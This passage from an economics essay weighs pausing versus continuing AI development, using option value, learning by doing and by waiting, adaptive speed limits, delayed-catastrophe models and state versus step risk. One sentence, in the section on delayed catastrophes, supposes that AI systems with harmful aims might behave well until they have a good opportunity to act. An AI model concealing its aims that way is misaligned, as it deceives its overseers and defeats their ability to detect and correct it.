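Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it, which is 773 − 545, or about 227. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never, which is 773 − 600, or 173. The difference of about 55 is the cost of delay itself, since building next year regardless of the price is worth that much less than building now. Fisher's proof leaves out this difference because it cancels terms as if postponing were the best choice even without news, which is not true here.

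Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general relation between quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one postpones the project, while Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from being able to postpone it, given that one will learn. The two are equal if, without news, the project would have no positive value now or later. They are also equal if waiting involves no loss and its only effect is to bring news, as in the running example so far.

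Quasi-option value and the net gain from waiting differ when delay reduces the payoff. Suppose waiting before stage three reduces it by 0.5, whatever the planner decides afterwards. The quasi-option value is still 0.95, but the net gain from waiting falls to 0.45. If waiting reduces the payoff by 2, the quasi-option value is unchanged, but the planner should go ahead at once. A positive quasi-option value is therefore a reason to wait but doesn't show that waiting is best. Traeger finds Dixit and Pindyck's measure simpler for deciding, because postponing is right whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value is more useful for seeing why, since it separates what people gain by learning from what they lose by delay.

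### When there is nothing useful to learn

The OECD's chapter points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, but this is true only of gains from learning. Waiting can still be worthwhile for other reasons, as the investor's rule shows when volatility is zero. If a project's value is certain to grow by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the investor should wait until the project is worth 1.67 times its cost, even though there is nothing to learn by waiting. A pause in AI development could similarly be worthwhile because safety methods improve during it, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

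For waiting to have value, what the planner learns must also be able to change the decision. The research in the running example has value because 0.5 and 4.5 percent lie on opposite sides of the 2.75 percent limit. If the possible risks were 2.3 and 2.7 percent, the average would still be 2.5, but the planner would go ahead either way and the research would be worthless. The research would also be worthless if stage three's benefit were 30 instead of 3, because the planner would then accept any risk up to 22 percent, and both 0.5 and 4.5 are below that. People who expect enormous benefits from AI may therefore see little value in waiting, even if they agree with everyone else about the risks.

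Research is rarely conclusive. If the study is right only four times out of five, the risk is 1.3 percent after a reassuring result and 3.7 percent after an alarming one. The planner should still follow the result, but the study's value falls from 0.95 to 0.52. If the study is right only 55 percent of the time, the risk is just 2.7 percent even after an alarming result. Waiting for such a study is a waste because the planner would go ahead whatever it found.

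All these calculations assume that new information arrives whether or not development continues. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild land, because people discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is less obviously true of AI, where some dangers may show up only in more capable systems.

### When waiting does permanent damage

In the land problem, preserving the land for another period leaves every choice open. In some other problems, restraint also involves a step that cannot be undone. Cutting carbon emissions requires power plants and equipment whose cost nobody can recover if warming turns out to be mild, while continuing to emit leaves carbon dioxide in the atmosphere for centuries. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between these two irreversible effects. The prospect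 of learning more is a reason to emit less now, in case the damage is severe and permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment turns out to be unnecessary.

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, review attempts to determine which reason is stronger. Pindyck modelled a costly, irrecoverable investment in cutting emissions when the future harm from pollution is uncertain, and found that greater uncertainty justifies cutting later. The same logic led to the opposite conclusion about wild land, but here the cut is the irreversible step. Even in Alistair and David Ulph's model, which leaves out the irrecoverable costs of pollution control, whether the prospect of learning justifies lower emissions depends on technical assumptions about people's preferences and how they learn. Saphores and Carr's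 own model makes the amount of pollution itself uncertain. They find no simple rule when that uncertainty is small, but when it is large enough, emissions should fall at once. In their model, harm rises faster than the amount of pollution, so large random swings increase the expected harm.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper covers the case where the irreversible step is a failure to act, such as not controlling pollution before a lake passes the point of recovery. The correction for future news is then the difference between what the news is worth if people control the pollution now and what it is worth if they don't. In the land problem, one of these values is zero because nobody can use the news once the land is developed. When both are positive, the correction can favour either choice.

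The same question arises for a pause before stage three, and the answer depends on what the pause puts at risk. The pause might become permanent, and the world would then never get the benefits of stage three. In the running example, even a 75 percent chance of this would leave waiting slightly better than going ahead at once, because the average net gain from stage three is so small. Systems already in use might also be dangerous while people wait, which is called state risk. An added 0.9 percent chance of catastrophe during the wait would cancel the whole benefit of the research, because it threatens all 107 and not just the last 3.

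### When expected news justifies more risk now

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition that determines whether the prospect of learning calls for more caution or less. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate it for someone deciding how much of a possibly harmful good to consume. Let j(c, p) be the best expected value obtainable later, where c is consumption today and p is beliefs about the harm at the time of the later decision. The prospect of better information lowers the best c if the slope of j with respect to c is a concave function of p, and raises it if the slope is convex.

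Better information spreads out the beliefs people may end up with. Some will learn that the harm is severe and others that it is slight, while the average belief stays the same. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average value, so consuming more today becomes less attractive.

The condition explains why caution is always the answer in the land problem. Once the land is developed, no choice is left, so its expected value is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, which is linear in p. Preserved land is worth the better of two such averages, which is convex in p. The change in later value from developing is therefore a linear function minus a convex one, which is concave. If people still have choices to make whether or not they take the first step, the change is the difference between two convex functions, which can be concave or convex.

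In the running example, expected news can justify taking more risk at an earlier stage. Suppose the planner has finished stage one, so that stopping is worth 103, and is deciding on stage two. The situation after stage two is worth 106.28 if no news will come and 107.23 if free research will settle the risk of stage three by then. If the risk of stage two is 3.5 percent instead of 2 percent, going on is worth 0.965 × 106.28, or 102.6, without the research, so the planner should stop, but it is worth 103.5 with the research, so the planner should continue. The prospect of learning about stage three is therefore a reason to take stage two as well as a reason to wait before stage three. This supports the developers' argument, provided that the news comes in time and that they can still stop after stage two.

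Gollier and colleagues asked whether economics supports the precautionary principle. The principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration and holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic over two periods, and the harm depends on the total amount consumed. They compare two societies that face the same risk today, but only one expects science to reveal more about it before the second period.

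Expecting to learn more about a risk has two opposing effects on restraint today. People can cut back later if the news is bad, so they have less need to hold back now. But they will also consume more after good news, which makes their future exposure riskier from today's point of view, and cautious people respond by holding back now. Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of learning leads to more restraint today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion here is −u″/u′, where u is utility, and prudence is −u‴/u″, which measures how much more people save when their future income becomes riskier. The result is basically the same if people cannot undo past consumption.

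For the utility functions in Jones's models, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Most estimates put γ above 1, in which case the model implies that people who expect better science should consume more of the suspect good now, contrary to the precautionary principle. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* mentions that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose odds are unknown, is another effect that may support the principle.

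The result depends on harm building up gradually and on people being able to limit it by consuming less later. It may apply to the slow spread of AI systems that people can still withdraw. It doesn't apply to a single step that might cause extinction, because no later restraint could make up for extinction. Such a step is closer to the land problem, where the prospect of learning more is always a reason to wait, though the benefits lost by waiting may still outweigh it.

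## Learning about the danger by going ahead and by waiting

The developers' third premise is that people will notice the danger in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, compare two ways of finding out about a danger. Learning by doing means finding out by developing or deploying the technology further, but people may scale up something dangerous that they cannot scale back. Learning by waiting means finding out as time passes, without going further, but people give up benefits in the meantime.

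### What a quiet record proves

Much of what people learn about a danger comes from the absence of bad news. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The dangerous type causes visible incidents at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and the safe type causes none. The chance that the dangerous type stays quiet for four years is e^(−0.5 × 4), or 13.5 percent. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the technology is dangerous after four quiet years is

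(0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 12 percent

Now suppose that a dangerous technology shows signs of danger only above a capability level that nobody has reached yet. Four years without such signs are then just as likely with a dangerous technology as with a safe one, so the probability of danger stays at 50 percent, and it would stay there even after forty such years.

People may not know which of these cases they are in. Suppose the 50 percent consists of a 25 percent chance of the visible danger and a 25 percent chance of the hidden one. Four quiet years then lower the total to 36 percent, and more quiet years cannot lower it below a third. After the first four, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining danger is hidden. A good safety record is therefore a reason to think catastrophe less likely, but also to expect less warning if it comes.

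### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study an economy in which evidence about the danger comes only from the passage of time. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. There is a probability p that the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and a share η of those sectors cannot switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, p falls, as in the example of the quiet years.

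Suppose both technologies are equally well suited to every sector. If Q_O and Q_N are the annual outputs of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, ρ the discount rate, and D the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > pλη · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is this year's extra output. On the right, pλ is the hazard rate of the disaster. The bracket there is the loss to a trapped sector, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

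The best adoption path is gradual. Sectors where the technology could do little damage should switch early, and the others should follow as p falls. It is also typically convex, which means that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a one-in-two chance of being trapped. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Their formula gives these dates:

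| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology enters its first sectors sooner, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it takes 16 years longer to reach every sector. Its damage also grows faster, and in a trapped sector that damage lasts for ever. In the formula, raising g_N from 2.6 to 3.8 percent shrinks ρ − g_N from 1.4 to 0.2 percent, which makes the lasting damage seven times as large relative to current output. Delay also matters less when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. As g_N approaches the discount rate, the best rate of adoption falls to nearly zero. That extreme result depends on treating every extra unit of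 output as equally valuable however rich people become, an assumption that Jones's models drop.

Private firms would switch earlier than the planner, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

This result supports slower use of AI more than slower development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a society that waits adopts something better. Halting development would lose that gain. But the model leaves out any danger that arises in a laboratory before anyone adopts the technology.

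A more serious difficulty is that the planner learns about the danger even when no one is using the technology. In the slower of the two cases, the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent during 18 years in which no sector uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They concede that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

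### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models adoption as the source of evidence about harm. The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of AI adoption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this before the second period equals the adoption level, so the planner is certain to discover the harm under complete adoption and learns nothing without any adoption.

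Suppose, using invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, the planner should adopt if the probability of harm p is below 25 percent. Now suppose adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then withdraw a harmful system. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 4p in the first period and 1 − p in the second, because AI stays in use only if it is harmless. The total is positive for any p below 40 percent. A planner who thinks the risk is 35 percent should therefore adopt AI, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it is harmful.

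If people cannot withdraw the system, the initial risk determines whether the chance to learn favours more or less adoption. At a risk of 20 percent, a planner who cannot learn would adopt fully, but one who can learn should adopt at two-thirds of full scale, so that the remaining third escapes the damage if the harm comes to light. At 28 percent, a planner who cannot learn would not adopt at all, while one who can should adopt at 43 percent of full scale.

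Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist wouldn't. The entries show how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period.

| Source of evidence | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption itself | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
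| Laboratory work | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

So economists who agree about the benefits and the risks can still disagree about the pace, because they expect the evidence to come from different sources. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in a test much as they do in use, but less well where people adapt. A test might show that generative AI makes school assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it.

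Environmental economists had reached a similar result about land. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) reports that Miller and Lad and, separately, Freeman showed in 1984 that if developing a resource is the only way to learn about it, one should develop at least a small part. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano find it more plausible that the chance of learning grows with the amount developed, just as a company that drills deeper is more likely to learn whether there is oil. They also allow for some information to arrive without development. The value of testing can then lead a planner to preserve more land, because someone who would otherwise have developed all of it may develop only a part and observe the results.

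Small trials are the most attractive way to learn by doing, but they work only if we can learn about the large scale from the small one. A limited release of today's AI systems can reveal a good deal about how people misuse them, but much less about systems that can do things no current system can.

### When only an accident can stop the experiment

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study several users of a new machine that may or may not be reliable. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft. After such batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. In the simplest version of the model, a good machine never breaks down, so one breakdown proves the machine is bad.

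How willing people should be to try the machine depends on what a breakdown costs. Suppose that the old machine costs 1 a year, which comes to 20 in present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. The new one costs nothing to run if it is good, but breaks down once every two years on average if it is bad. The user tries it and switches back after the first breakdown. With a bad machine, the expected cost of this plan is

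0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) × (h + 20)

where h is the cost of a breakdown and the fraction discounts for the time until it happens. If h is 4, the total is 21.8, only 1.8 more than never trying the new machine, while a good machine saves 20. The user should therefore try it even if it is 90 percent likely to be bad. If h is 1,000, the total is 927, and the user should try the machine only if the chance that it is bad is below about 2 percent.

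In Keller and Rady's model, users become more confident in a technology with every day that passes without a breakdown, so once they find it worth starting, only a breakdown can make them stop. A developer who plans to continue until there is evidence of danger is in the same position. The developer needs an accident bad enough to change minds but mild enough to survive, because if the first breakdown is the catastrophe, nobody will be left to learn from it.

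Keller and Rady also show that when users can learn from each other's breakdowns, each is tempted to let someone else take the risk. But the prospect of others joining in later also encourages each user to start at a level of doubt that would have stopped a lone user. The temptation is stronger than the encouragement, so the group experiments less than it would if its members cooperated.

In the model, a breakdown harms only the user whose machine fails, but an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who had no say in the experiment. That gives each competing AI company a reason to take more risk than a cooperating group would, so the model doesn't show that these companies experiment too little.

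### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer chooses at each date how far to raise a technology's level, which can never be lowered. People learn more both as the level rises and as time passes. Someone at a low level late on and someone at a high level early on may each know things the other doesn't. Even their combined knowledge can leave something out, such as a side effect that appears only after years of use at scale.

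A regulator that wants to control the pace of development may know less than the developer. Their interests also differ because the developer bears less of the harm than society does or captures an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information and allowing for what it will learn on the way. That path sets the highest level allowed at each date. The developer may not exceed the limit and pays nothing for staying at or below it. How far the limit rises depends on new information. This is a form of pacing, or limiting how fast a technology's capabilities grow without halting development.

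A regulator cannot know what a developer will find out or exactly how much risk it is willing to take, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by society's expected payoff when these unknowns turn out as badly as possible. In their first theorem, they prove that no tax, cap or combination of the two guarantees society a higher expected payoff than the adaptive speed limit.

A one-step example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose society gains 1 from the next level if the technology is good and loses 3 if it is bad, while the developer gains 2 if it is good and loses 3 if it is bad. The regulator puts the chance that the technology is bad at 20 percent, so the step is worth 0.2 to society on average and the regulator allows it. Now suppose the developer privately investigates.

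- If it will find a risk of either 10 or 30 percent, with equal chances, it goes ahead in both cases. Society would have preferred to stop at 30 percent, but its average payoff is still 0.2.
- If it will find 50 percent with a chance of one in four and 10 percent otherwise, it stops at 50 percent to protect itself. Society's average payoff rises to 0.45.

A developer that is more willing to take risks than society stops only when the news is bad enough that society would want to stop too. Society therefore benefits whenever the developer goes slower than the regulator's limit, and the worst case is a developer that always goes as fast as the limit allows. In that case, the regulator does as well as it would have by running the technology itself. No rule can do better when the developer knows nothing the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome.

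The second theorem shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to abandon it, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, no alternative would do at least as well in every case from then on and better in some. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, but they must set the same limit and must not, on balance, charge the developer for going right up to it. If such a rule pays the developer more as it gets closer to the limit, the regulator would do better to flatten those payments once development is under way, because a developer with private bad news would then stop sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out every alternative of this kind by working backwards from the last date.

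This matters for anyone who promises to stop later, because people have little reason to rely on a rule that its author will want to change. But the guarantee protects society only against surprises about the developer. It relies on the regulator's estimate of the danger, so if that estimate is too low, the limit will be too high. It also assumes that there is one developer and that the regulator can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

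### Unknown thresholds and delayed catastrophes

In some cases, a catastrophe happens when people pass a particular point, rather than being possible on any day. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel modelled natural catastrophes this way in the 1990s, with a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014) deals with climate policy when there may be such tipping points. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, explain that Tsur and Zemel's approach assumes the catastrophe happens as soon as anyone crosses the threshold, so every level that people have reached without one must be safe. All the danger is then step risk, and staying at the current level only means giving up the benefits of going further.

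Even so, a good record can make people more confident in the technology overall while each further step becomes more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Moving from 0 to 10 carries a risk of 5 percent. If the technology reaches 40 without a catastrophe, the chance that a threshold exists falls to 37.5 percent. But any threshold must now lie in the remaining 60 points, so moving from 40 to 50 carries a risk of 6.25 percent.

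Liski and Salanié add a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. For example, warming may make the melting of the Greenland ice sheet inevitable decades before it happens. A planner who sees nothing wrong therefore cannot tell whether the present level is safe. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the legacy of the past. This probability falls while nothing happens and people take no new steps, and it is higher after a fast rise to the present level than after a slow one.

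An invented example shows how much the pace can matter. Suppose each new level of a technology has a 10 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe if no earlier level has done so, and the catastrophe follows after five years on average. If developers take one step and five years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy (the chance that one has already been triggered) falls from 10 to about 4 percent. If they take five steps one year apart, the legacy just after the fifth is about 32 percent, even if no catastrophe has occurred. With five years between steps, it would be about 16 percent. The slower developers reach the same level but know far more about whether they are safe there. AI systems with harmful aims would create this kind of delay between trigger and catastrophe if they behaved well until they had a good opportunity to act.

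The best response to a large legacy depends on whether restraint still helps once a catastrophe is on its way. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which the planner would stop if every step revealed its result at once with the level the planner would choose if a catastrophe were certain to come.

If the level chosen under certain catastrophe is the higher of the two, the best policy never cuts back, and a larger legacy justifies going further. The planner becomes fatalistic and takes the benefits while they last. This happens when cutting back would do little to reduce the damage. If that level is the lower one, a planner with a large legacy should cut back early and sharply. As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner grows more confident and lets the level rise again, eventually to the starting point or beyond. During an epidemic, for example, a government that puts a high value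 on life might impose a strict lockdown and later tolerate more infections than there were when the lockdown began.

For AI, the choice between these policies depends on whether people could still limit the damage from systems already in use, for instance by withdrawing them. If they could, Liski and Salanié's results support a temporary pause after a period of rapid progress, even without any sign of trouble. If a triggered catastrophe would destroy everything regardless, a large legacy gives no reason to hold back, and developers have to be cautious before they take each new step.

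### If the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that people should not count on the evidence arriving in time. Irving is chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, previously held that role at the UK AI Security Institute, and before that worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and it reflects how many basic questions about AI remain in dispute. He thinks these disputes probably won't end until it is too late to change course, so he argues that AI development should pause now.

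The best reply is that people have made this argument before, and going ahead then taught us a great deal. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people much about their benefits and dangers. A pause might also fail to answer Irving's questions if they concern how smarter-than-human systems behave, since studying weaker systems for longer may not reveal this.

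The reply is strongest against dangers that would already have shown up in the systems built since 2023. Irving is mainly concerned about more capable systems, and if their dangers appear only at that level, the uneventful years since the letter are no evidence against them. His argument also doesn't depend on learning anything during a pause, because someone who believes the risk is 50 percent should refuse to take it under all but the most permissive of Jones's assumptions. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether smaller failures would come before a fatal one, and whether people would recognise them.

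There may also be little time for such failures to appear. In an interview published by Tom Reed, Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If a technology has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause a visible incident every two years on average, two years without an incident would lower the chance of danger only to 27 percent, and three years would lower it to 18 percent.

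## When faster development lowers total risk

A pause like the one Irving wants would have its own dangers. Nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses already exist, and further progress might help people deal with them. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue on these grounds that slowing technology down can raise the total risk. (Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee.) They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

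The argument depends on a distinction Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* between state risk, which builds up over time, and step risk, which comes from making a particular advance. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the first superintelligent AI as a step risk. The danger jumps when someone creates it and then probably stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent all later ones.

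Speed matters most for state risk. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 18 percent if people take 20 years to get through the dangerous levels of technology and 9.5 percent if they take 10.

### Adding up the hazard by technology level

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology, A. One way to find the cumulative hazard H is to add up the hazard over all future time. But if technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level exactly once, so one can also go through the levels and multiply the hazard at each by the time spent there:

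H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ is the speed of progress in levels per year, so each level takes 1/Ȧ years. Doubling the speed at every level halves H, because people pass through the same dangerous levels but spend half as long at each.

Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent at today's level of technology, 2 percent at the next level, 1 percent at the one after that, and zero from then on. The cumulative risk is 30 percent if each level lasts ten years, but 16 percent if each lasts five. The faster path is still more dangerous at first, with a 12 percent risk over the first ten years instead of 5 percent. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, even when concern for the long term is not.

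Stopping permanently has the worst result in this model because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. If that level is even slightly above zero, H grows without limit and the chance of survival, e^(−H), falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

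This may take a very long time, though. At 0.1 percent a year, the Stern Review's figure, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a thousand. The result is a strong objection to halting technology permanently but a weak one to pausing it for a few years.

The case for speed also requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may only bring it forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. If the hazard were instead 0.1 percent a year at today's level of technology and 1 percent at every later level, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years if it stopped development and about 100 if it continued.

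### When haste makes each advance more dangerous

To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress, Ȧ, raised to a power ζ. Faster progress then means a higher hazard for a shorter time, and the total step risk of crossing a given level of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If ζ is 2, perhaps because developers in a hurry test less, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard from step risk.

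The table below uses invented numbers. The world faces a state risk of 1 percent a year while it crosses a dangerous stretch of technology, and is safe afterwards. In the last two columns, step risk adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard if the crossing takes ten years. In the final column, ζ is 2.

| Time to cross | State risk only | With step risk that is the same at any speed | With step risk that haste makes worse |
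|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 14% | 22% |

When haste makes step risk worse, the best crossing time in this example is ten years. A faster crossing adds more step risk than it removes state risk, and a slower one adds more state risk than it removes step risk. The December 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, gives the general result. If step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

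Slow progress still reaches every dangerous level, while a permanent halt avoids the levels ahead and their step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if all the risk came from new advances, a complete halt would be the safest path. In the final column of the table, a halt carries less cumulative risk than a ten-year crossing for the first 20 years, and more after that.

### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

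If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it is not obvious why more technology should ever make it safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain this by a wealth effect. In their model, a planner can give up some of the consumption that technology makes possible in order to lower the hazard, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. A now stands for the highest possible consumption and x for the share of it that people keep. The hazard rate is

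δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and giving up consumption lowers it.

The planner gives up consumption whenever the added safety is worth more than the lost welfare. In a poor society, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner gives up none and the hazard rises with technology. As in Jones's models, the planner becomes more cautious as wealth grows, and eventually starts giving up consumption for safety, so the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

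Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls fast enough, which in this model requires the curvature of utility, γ, to be above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow because the sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite. With γ below 1, the hazard never approaches zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and growth and discount rates of 2 percent. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and choose the other numbers so that the hazard peaks in about 25 years. With these values, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly leapt ten years ahead, the hazard would immediately rise by 22 percent, but the chance of long-term survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points because the world would skip ten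 dangerous years. A planner who expects faster growth can also be more careful in advance, because there is a richer future to protect.

But very slow growth can be as bad as none. With the same numbers, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than t⁵, so catastrophe would be certain if technology improved by the same amount every year.

In the long run, the planner in this model puts nearly everything that technology makes possible into safety. With these numbers, the share of potential consumption that people keep eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years, though people still get richer. The planner may discount the future at any rate, but must balance safety against consumption correctly and be able to enforce that balance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal.

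Competition is another reason to doubt that greater wealth will lead to greater safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the size of the market determines whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous when it arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though they would expect a loss from achieving AGI.

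With good policy, faster progress can also reduce step risk, because the planner has reason to spend more on safety while progress is fast and the hazard is higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once such spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total step risk for γ up to 2, unless more advanced technologies are much safer to develop than earlier ones. But they warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works like this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Safety tests of AI models are more like the equipment, because each new model needs testing.

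### The dispute over the "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines the hypothesis that humanity is in such a period, and that risk is high now but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries.

The hypothesis greatly affects how much value a catastrophe would destroy. If the risk is 20 percent in every century forever, the expected future is worth only four times as much as a single century. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, the future is worth about 640 times as much as a single century. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore weakens both the long-term case for speed, because there would be no safe period to reach, and the case for stopping,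 because a catastrophe would destroy less expected value.

Thorstad thinks there is no good support for the hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall greatly. People who believe the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, but future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Hopes that humanity will become wiser are too vague to justify expecting such a large fall. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it probably wouldn't happen soon enough to protect them from hostile AI or engineered diseases.

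Thorstad counts the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but criticises Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of the curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that advocates have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, but reply that their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism.

One objection to the 2020 model was that its danger came from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI and bioterrorism think the danger comes from technology. In the new model, technology itself raises the hazard.

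Thorstad also doubts that spending more can always buy safety, since safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The new model rules this out by assuming that β is greater than α, which means a society could always become safer by holding its consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that without this assumption catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, but this does not show that the assumption is true.

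The new model also still assumes that policy is optimal. Thorstad expects countries to spend too little on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

### Speeding up one technology

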